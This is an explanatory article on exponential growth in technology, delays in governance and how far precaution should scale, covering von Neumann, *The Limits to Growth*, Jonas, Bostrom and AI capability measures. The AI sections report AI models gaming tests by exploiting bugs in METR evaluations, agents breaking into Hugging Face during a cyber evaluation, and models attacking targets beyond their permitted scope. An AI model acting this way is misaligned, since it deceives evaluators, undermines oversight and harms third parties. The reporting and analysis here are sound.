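# Exponential technological growth, the stakes of governance, and how far precaution should scale with them

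## Exponential growth, governance and precaution: the terms and the argument

The capabilities of some technologies double at regular intervals. Legislatures and regulators often need years to notice a problem, agree on a rule and bring it into force. A long-standing argument starts from this mismatch. It holds that institutions that cope well with slow, steady change will fail when a technology doubles quickly, and that caution should increase with the harm the technology could do. Early versions concerned nuclear weapons, population and pollution. Recent ones often concern artificial intelligence (AI), including essays that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published in June and September 2026.

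The argument combines arithmetic, a claim about how people and institutions behave, and a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Someone can accept the arithmetic without accepting the other two parts.

### Terms

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) uses a miser to show the difference. If he hides $10 under his mattress every year, his hoard grows linearly. If he invests $100 at 7 percent, he earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and more than $8 in the third, because the interest earns interest.

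The doubling time, written T, is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. After a time t the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). The miser's investment doubles in about 10 years, so after 30 years it has doubled three times and is worth about 2^3 = 8 times what he put in. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time. (The 70 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69, rounded up for convenience.)

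Suppose that two quantities both start at 1. One adds a unit every year and the other doubles every year.

| Years elapsed | Adds one a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

After one year the two quantities are equal, so an observer with only that year's figures could not tell which one was doubling. After ten years the doubling quantity is about 93 times the other.

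Something that keeps doubling also gives little warning before it reaches a fixed limit. Meadows and colleagues retell a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size daily and would cover a pond in 30 days. An owner who decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond will act on day 29, with one day left.

"Exponential" describes the shape of growth, not its speed. In 1650 the world's population was growing at roughly 0.3 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of nearly 250 years, so rulers had no need to respond quickly. Whether doubling causes trouble depends on how long it takes compared with the time people need to respond.

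Capability is what a technology can do, measured by a stated yardstick such as the number of calculations a computer performs per second. Technology governance covers the laws, standards, voluntary commitments and institutions that steer how people develop and use a technology. The stakes of a decision are the size, reach and reversibility of the benefits and harms that depend on it. The definition includes benefits because a decision to withhold a useful medicine also has high stakes. The response delay, L, is the time from the first sign of a problem to the day a rule takes effect, including the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm will occur. Its versions differ in how much evidence they require and how strong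 a response they allow.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion, and evidence could overturn any of them.

1. The capability of some technologies doubles at a roughly constant interval. A lengthening doubling time would undermine this premise. So would a levelling off, since growth along an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part. The premise also loses its point if the yardstick keeps doubling while the technology's practical effects do not.

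2. The harm that a technology could do rises with its capability. Cases in which capability doubled many times while the worst plausible accident or misuse stayed about the same size would count against this. So would evidence that defences improve as fast as the means of attack.

3. Institutions respond after a delay, and the delay does not shrink when the technology speeds up. During a delay L, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). A two-year delay therefore lets a technology that doubles yearly grow fourfold, and one that doubles every six months grow sixteenfold. Institutions that had regularly acted within a single doubling time would be counterexamples, as would rules that legislators wrote in advance and that took effect automatically.

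4. People underestimate doubling, a tendency that psychologists call exponential growth bias, and so they notice problems late. This would matter less if the experts who advise governments turned out to be free of the bias, or if forecasters erred as often in the other direction by extending curves that then flattened.

5. Therefore governance must start earlier, act on weaker evidence and apply more caution as the stakes rise. A record of frequent and expensive false alarms, meaning precautions against harms that would not have occurred, would weaken this conclusion. So would evidence that early rules had blocked benefits as large as the harms they were meant to prevent.

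The four premises imply that the problem will be larger if the response is late, but they do not justify early action on their own. The conclusion also requires that acting too early does less harm than acting too late, and that someone can tell at an early stage which action would help. A regulator could know that capability will grow sixteenfold before a rule takes effect without knowing what the rule should require.

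### Von Neumann on speed and scale

The mathematician John von Neumann was one of the first people to set out most of the premises, but he resisted the conclusion. He had worked on nuclear weapons and early computers, and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* magazine published his essay *Can we survive technology?* in June 1955. The essay, about the next 25 years, stood out in a series called "The Fabulous Future", for which *Fortune* had also signed up the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, according to the news site The Free Press.

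Von Neumann attributed the danger to the limited size of the earth. Human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so faster machines had mainly let people run larger operations in the same time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry had spread over more territory and nations had joined into larger political units, and this expansion had absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By 1955 the effects of technology spanned the whole earth, leaving no room for further expansion. He feared that in war even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could be decisive before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure, which is the most acute form of response delay.

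In his article "Defense in Atomic War", von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945. He noted that this makes a thousandfold increase over ten years (2^10 is 1,024).

Yet he advised against banning dangerous technologies. Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, he argued, and the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilise. Governments that tried to separate secret military science from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, because a country that broke it could gain a military advantage. But a world able to create such an enforcer would already have settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous. He also thought that banning technology went against the spirit of industrial civilisation, and that people would accept it only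 after the disasters they feared had happened. In his view, that left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with new political forms that nobody could yet specify.

His own forecasts give some support to this modesty. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be deliberately changing the climate on a vast scale, but neither happened. He did observe that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have unintentionally warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He warned that most first guesses about how a technology will change politics turn out wrong, so people should not take present difficulties or proposed reforms too seriously. This poses a problem for anyone who wants rules based on weak early evidence, because such rules rest on first guesses.

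The case against bans is less secure. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries across the world phased out the main ozone-depleting chemicals without a world government. But those chemicals gave no country a military advantage, and von Neumann's reasoning about enforcement applies most strongly to technologies that do give one.

### Growth combined with delay

*The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to study the mismatch between growth and response. The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and industrialists, sponsored the work. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated how population, food production, industry, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources affect one another. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years,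 and the most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity.

This result depends largely on delays. Some carcinogens may take up to 20 years to produce symptoms, so pollution can pass the danger point long before anyone detects the harm. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement level, because so many future parents are already alive. The book explains that delays have serious effects only when the system is changing rapidly. A driver copes with the short delay between seeing the road and braking by not driving too fast. If the driver is blindfolded and relies on a passenger's directions, the delay grows and the only safe course is to slow down. Political and social institutions add further delay because they change slowly and almost never in anticipation of a need.

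Meadows and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their policy advice. They wrote that the sooner people began working towards a stable state, the better their chances of reaching it. They also wanted society to answer three questions before adopting a technology widely: what its physical and social side-effects would be, what social changes it would require and how long these would take, and which limit growth would run into next.

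The main dispute was over technology. Meadows and colleagues report that technological optimism was the most common reaction to their findings, and they tried to answer it with their model. When they assumed ample nuclear energy and recycling, pollution stopped growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. Doubling farmland yields then let industrial output quadruple, which cancelled the pollution cut and brought back the pollution crisis. Even with perfect birth control added, growth ended before 2100.

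These runs prove less than they seem to, because each remedy is a single improvement while population and industry keep compounding. A fourfold cut in pollution offsets two doublings of output, which take about 20 years at world industry's 1963–1968 growth rate of 7 percent a year. A quantity that keeps doubling will always outgrow a one-off remedy. A remedy that itself improved by a constant percentage each year might keep up, but these runs don't show whether real remedies improve that way.

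Meadows and colleagues cautioned that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and that their model held social patterns, such as attitudes to family size, fixed. Those patterns changed, and population grew less than expected. The book forecast around 7 billion people about 30 years later, unless death rates rose sharply; the actual figure in 2000 was a little over 6 billion, largely because birth rates had fallen. The overshoot mechanism is sound wherever growth is fast, feedback is slow and a limit exists, but the population forecast shows how easily one can misjudge how long a particular curve will keep doubling.

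### Jonas on duty at a new scale

In the lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) asked why the present generation owes restraint to people who do not yet exist, which neither the model nor von Neumann's essay explains. He returned to the lecture's central ideas in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

Jonas argued that earlier ethics dealt with people who lived at the same time. "Love thy neighbor", for example, concerns someone within reach. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for the remote, unintended results of a good act, and people assumed that they could not harm nature as a whole. In his view, these assumptions no longer hold, because the effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone. Past experience is also a weaker guide, because each generation acts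 in a world that its predecessors have altered. Jonas held that people therefore have a duty to know as much about the consequences of their actions as the scale of those actions demands. They cannot fully meet this duty, because their ability to predict lags behind their ability to act, and he concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

He proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He meant it more for public policy than for private conduct, and saw that representative government was poorly suited to following it, because the unborn have no vote and no lobby. His book adds a stricter rule, that no one may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humankind as a whole, which *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes in a review for the Claremont Review of Books.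 The book also recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining distant harms vividly enough to feel them and act in time.

Jonas's case for caution does not depend on exponential growth. His reasons are the reach, accumulation and irreversibility of what people can now do, and they would apply equally to a technology that had acquired global effects slowly. Someone who doubts that capability will keep doubling can still accept his case, though not the urgency that a short doubling time would add.

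Critics objected more to the foundations of Jonas's ethics than to his description of the problem. One objection was that people who do not yet exist cannot hold rights, so it is unclear how anyone can owe them a duty. Jonas answered that responsibility need not rest on rights, and took a parent's care for a dependent child as his model. He answered the objection that facts about nature cannot yield duties by arguing that living things already strive to go on existing, which gives value a basis in nature. The Claremont reviewer was not fully persuaded and asked whether people can derive norms for their well-being simply from the extreme threats they face. Jonas had admitted in the lecture that he was stuck on a related problem, which was that modern science had given people new powers and had also eroded the basis for norms to govern those powers.

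Other critics have accused him of eco-authoritarianism because he considered whether averting an ecological crisis might require tyranny and a noble lie. The book credits Marxist states with some advantages in theory, such as central planning and an ascetic morality, but finds that in practice they were as devoted to technology and material gain as their rivals.

Jonas also defended people who issue alarming forecasts. He wrote that they make such forecasts to prevent the outcome, and that it would be unjust to mock them afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. That is fair to the forecasters, but it makes it harder to learn from the record. The harm doesn't happen after either a successful warning or a false alarm, so distinguishing them requires separate evidence about what would have happened without the precaution.

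## How rising capability changes the stakes

The argument's first two premises are that the capability of some technologies keeps doubling and that the possible harm rises with it. How fast AI doubles depends on the measure. The usual measures are the length of task a system can complete, its score on an index of many tests, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) and the price of a fixed level of performance.

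### Four yardsticks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. People and AI models attempt the same software tasks, and METR rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. It then estimates the probability p that a given model will complete a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Here h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 percent horizon of three hours. If β stays about the same from one model to the next, both horizons double at the same rate. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's 80 percent chart keeps the exponential shape.

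METR first reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months, based on models released since 2019. By 2026 the doubling time was usually given as about four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's reading of METR's newest update, published on 20 November 2026. On that reading, the doubling time is 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

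These readings have become less certain as horizons have grown, because a set of tasks cannot measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. In May 2026 METR called values above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it then had. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had used measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks in the November update, but titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

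Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

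Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Prices were still falling in late 2026. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had released the older model less than three months earlier.

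| Yardstick | Reported rate | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (50% success) | Doubles at regular intervals | 7 months at first, 3.6 to 4 months recently |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gains 14 points a year | None on its own scale |
| Training compute | Grows 4- to 5-fold a year | 5 to 6 months |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls 50-fold a year (median, 2025) | Halves about every 2 months |

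### Why one technology looks both exponential and linear

METR's chart shows exponential growth and Epoch's shows a nearly straight line, though they cover many of the same models. The charts differ because they use different units. Epoch's index uses an equation of the same form as METR's, in which a model's expected score on a test is σ(α(C − D)). C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. C takes the place of log h in METR's equation. When h doubles at regular intervals, log h rises by the same amount each time, so an index built like log h rises in a straight line.

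According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon among the models METR had measured. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. These figures match METR's own doubling times well, but they don't independently confirm them, because the conversion rate comes from METR's data.

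Neither unit measures harm, and equal steps on a scale need not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

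The growth factor for a response delay, 2^(L/T), therefore describes growth in only one measure. Anyone who concludes from it that AI will be sixteen times as dangerous when a rule takes effect must also show that danger rises in proportion to that measure.

### The S-curve hypothesis

Early data can fit either an exponential or an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-shaped curve fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted the curve to the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

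The fitted S-curve had a mean squared error of about 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

Their second model separates two technologies:

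h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is the capability of the base model, and r is the gain from training it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

Results from later models are evidence against both versions. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the first model's inflection point, so the ceiling must be less than twice GPT-5's horizon. METR put that horizon at 214 minutes in January 2026, which would place the ceiling below about seven hours. Fox gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month Ge and colleagues posted their paper. The two-part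 model has no published ceiling, but the two forecasts should have diverged more than four months before METR's November update, and Faisal reports that the exponential trend had not broken.

The seven-month exponential was also a poor forecast. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes would have given about 13 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the reported figure is about a working week. METR changed its tasks between the two readings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of tasks alone can't easily explain an error this large.

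Ge and colleagues also proved, more generally, that progress can look exponential for a long time when it combines several technologies whose effects multiply and which each follow an S-curve, with inflection points at regular intervals. The growth rate gradually declines as the technologies level off one after another. Doubling times should therefore lengthen before the plateau, but those METR measured have shortened from seven months to about four.

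A different measure supports part of their account. OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text they have not seen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So base capability did stall in that period, and training for reasoning supplied most of the gains. But the measure improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it used little test text.

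Growth may still level off. Ge and colleagues called their model an alternative rather than a rebuttal, and they are right that continued doubling depends on new breakthroughs, which a fitted curve cannot guarantee.

Growth might instead speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. METR concluded that scores on the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI doing research work. If five index points still make a doubling, this pace cuts the doubling time almost in half.

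This evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts Ord's argument that one unusually large training run accounts for part of the jump and that the true factor is about 1.4. Rodriguez adds that the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its rivals, which would make sense if Anthropic had been catching up. Ajeya Cotra of METR told critics that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

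### Three routes from capability to harm

Suppose that a technology's capability starts at 1 and doubles every year. The table follows three kinds of harm, with invented figures.

| Year | Capability | Yearly loss proportional to capability | Yearly loss with a threshold at 50 | Chance of ruin in that year | Chance of ruin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 million | $0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
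| 2 | 4 | $4 million | $0 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 16 | $16 million | $0 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 64 | $64 million | $500 million | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 | $256 million | $500 million | 25.6% | 43.0% |

Harm is easiest to manage when it grows in proportion to capability. Automated fraud might behave like this, with twice as many convincing messages producing twice as many victims. Losses grow quickly, but they are visible from the first year, so a regulator can measure them and extend the trend. Harm may not be proportional to capability, however. If it rose only with the square root of capability, eight doublings of capability would multiply harm by 16 rather than 256.

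When harm appears only above a threshold, past losses don't help predict it. In the example, losses are zero for five years and half a billion dollars in the sixth. Smooth improvement can produce a threshold whenever a task requires many steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a chain of 20 steps about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20). At 90 percent per step, it completes the chain 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, it does so 82 percent of the time.

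When capability doubles every year, a rough guess about the dangerous level can yield a fairly good guess about when the technology will reach it, provided the doubling time holds. Someone who thinks the threshold is 50 when it is 200 is wrong by a factor of four, but wrong about the date by only two years. If the doubling time is four months, the same mistake shifts the date by eight months.

Ruin is a loss from which no recovery is possible, so the chances accumulate over the years instead of averaging out. In the example, the yearly chance of ruin is proportional to capability. It looks negligible for several years, but by the end of year 8 the chance that ruin has already happened is 43 percent. If the yearly chance had stayed at 0.1 percent, the cumulative chance would have been about 0.9 percent.

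People who agree about capability can still disagree about which route applies. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. Both groups thought AI progress was unlikely to speed up threefold by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below half a percent. When asked to assume that the speed-up had happened, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst. Eighteen people are too few to settle anything, but their answers show that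 the second premise needs its own defence, even among people who accept the first.

### Falling prices and the vulnerable world

A capability also becomes more dangerous when more people hold it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on this point in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mainly to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

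Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need materials that are scarce and hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Cities could not survive, because a few people would want to destroy them even if almost nobody else did.

When a destructive technology gets cheaper, more people can obtain it, so someone is more likely to use it even if its power and people's intentions stay the same. Suppose one person in a million would use it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people have it, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 0.1 percent. If a million have it, the chance is 63 percent, and if ten million do, it is nearly certain.

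Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if it harmed them too. He argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

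Critics have focused on the remedy. Stopping every possible user of easily made nuclear weapons would require surveillance of nearly everyone, and Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny. A government might then cause one irreversible harm while guarding against another that may not exist. Bostrom's urn model also treats inventions as arriving one at a time with fixed effects, but how devastating a weapon is depends partly on the defences people have already built.

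Access to an AI capability also depends on more than price. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, however cheap the model is to run. That barrier fails if someone steals the model, uses prompts to get around its restrictions, or releases an equally capable model that anyone can download.

### Benefits and defences

As a system gets better at finding weaknesses in software, it becomes more useful both for attacking that software and for repairing it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Each flaw was an opportunity for an attacker until someone fixed it. Rising capability also brings benefits outside security.

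The danger depends on the ratio of attack to defence capability. If both double every four months, the ratio stays the same, however capable attackers become. If attack doubles every four months and defence every six, then after two years attack has grown 64-fold and defence 16-fold, so the ratio has quadrupled in the attackers' favour. AI could give defenders a compounding remedy, which Meadows and colleagues left out of their computer runs, but people still have to install the repairs, and they don't get twice as fast every few months.

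### Cyber capability as a test case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network was AISI's hardest hacking test. It had no deliberately planted way in, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12.

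These results look like a threshold. Performance on this test went from complete failure to complete success within one summer, and nothing in the earlier failures showed how close success was. The capability has also become cheap. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The results have limits because the network was a simulation and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its tests showed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability". It advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

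AI systems have also caused harm without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei inferred that the same misbehaviour by a more capable system would do far more damage. He called on developers to slow down, and some paused parts of their work.

His inference assumes that more capable systems will misbehave about as often. Expected damage is the frequency of misbehaviour multiplied by the damage each time, and better training might reduce the frequency while capability raises the damage. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But The Next Web reported in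 September 2026 that in AISI's simulated runs, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, in 29.2 percent of runs compared with 6.3 percent.

The newer model behaved much better or much worse, depending on the test. Even if misbehaviour fell from 48 percent to 1 percent, six doublings of the damage per incident would more than cancel the gain. Amodei's inference is sound for the worst plausible incident, but applying it to expected damage requires evidence of how often incidents occur, which these tests do not yet provide.

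### Whether slow adoption limits the effects

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a detailed reply to arguments from rapid AI progress. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the adoption of those products across the economy. Methods can improve fast, but people and organisations take years to change how they work, and they change slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also argue that high test scores are weak evidence of practical usefulness.

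Adoption figures for 2026 partly support them. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, the share doubles in about 28 months, roughly seven times as long as the time horizon takes to double. Adoption is much faster inside AI companies. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62 percent in a month, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

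AI systems also do worse on real work than on tests. Naam calculates that they reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than test scores would suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

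A constant gap between practical performance and test scores would add little delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. It matters more whether practical performance improves as fast as test scores, and the evidence on this conflicts. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than test-based forecasts implied. But OpenAI reports that agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 percent of tasks half as long in March. At that lower level of reliability, the length of task agents could complete more than doubled in seven months, though some of the change may come from researchers giving them different work.

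The argument from slow adoption is strongest against harms that grow with use, such as job losses or errors in hospitals, because a system that few organisations rely on can do little of this damage. It is weaker against harms that need only one user or one system. The break-in at Hugging Face did not require anyone else to have adopted AI, and neither would an attack by a criminal with $168. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too and that society should invest in resilience. But defences also have to spread through the economy. A hospital that takes three years to replace its old software stays exposed throughout, while an attacker can switch to a better model on the day it comes out.

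## Why people misjudge exponential growth

The argument's fourth premise is that people underestimate doubling and so notice problems late. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people for quick estimates without a calculator. Governments don't have to rely on quick estimates, so the premise also needs evidence about experts and official forecasters.

### The 1975 experiment and its critic

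The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the best-known experiment on how people misjudge exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that had grown exponentially and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. By January 2022, at least 320 works had cited the experiment, many of them after Covid-19 arrived.

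Hamann (2022) called the study "seriously flawed" in *On getting it right by being wrong*. He saw it as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics, and he urged them to check famous results before passing them on.

One weakness of tasks like this is that people must estimate the growth rate from the series before extending it, and small errors compound. Someone who reads a yearly factor of 2.7 as 2.5 will be about a third too low after five years. An error of that size would not produce answers below a tenth of the correct one, which would require reading 2.7 as about 1.7.

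Hamann's criticism is a good reason not to rely on the size of the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria reported, but later researchers also found the bias using other designs. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people estimated where curves on graphs were heading. Their estimates fell far short, even though the pandemic had made exponential growth a daily news topic. They were worst when the graph had an ordinary linear scale and the epidemic was already well advanced. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, some estimates were close.

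### What the Swiss students estimated

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report a Swiss experiment in which participants did not have to infer a growth rate. They questioned 227 university students on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the first wave of Covid-19 had closed the country's schools and most of its shops. Law, medicine and architecture were the most common subjects, and the researchers excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering.

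In one study, students imagined a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. Half were told that infections were growing by 26 percent a day, and half that they were doubling every three days, which is the same speed. The correct answer is about one million. The median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group, where 90 percent of students guessed too low, and 256,000 in the doubling-time group, where 67 percent did.

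People given a doubling time can estimate growth by counting doublings, a shortcut that a growth rate of 26 percent doesn't offer. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, and 974 × 2^10 is 997,376. The median answer of 256,000 is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times, so some students may have rounded the starting number, counted doublings and missed two.

The errors were smaller when growth was slower. At 9 percent a day, or one doubling every eight days, the correct answer is about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 in the growth-rate group and 15,000 in the doubling-time group. The second group's slight overestimate may come from rounding the 3.75 doublings in thirty days up to four, which would give about 15,600.

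The students showed the bias even though most of them knew about it. When Schonger and Sele asked how most other participants had answered the fast-growth question, 83 percent of the growth-rate group and 91 percent of the doubling-time group said that those answers were too low or far too low.

### Three models of the error

Researchers have proposed several "as-if" models of what people believe about a growing quantity. These formulas are meant to predict people's answers without describing how they think. If a quantity starts at K and grows at rate g per period, its true value after t periods is K(1 + g)^t.

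Wagenaar and Sagaria's model has two parameters:

belief = a × K × (1 + g)^(b × t)

Here a is at least 1 and raises the starting level, while b lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the exponent. A person with a = b = 1 has no bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman set a to 1, so b alone measures the bias.

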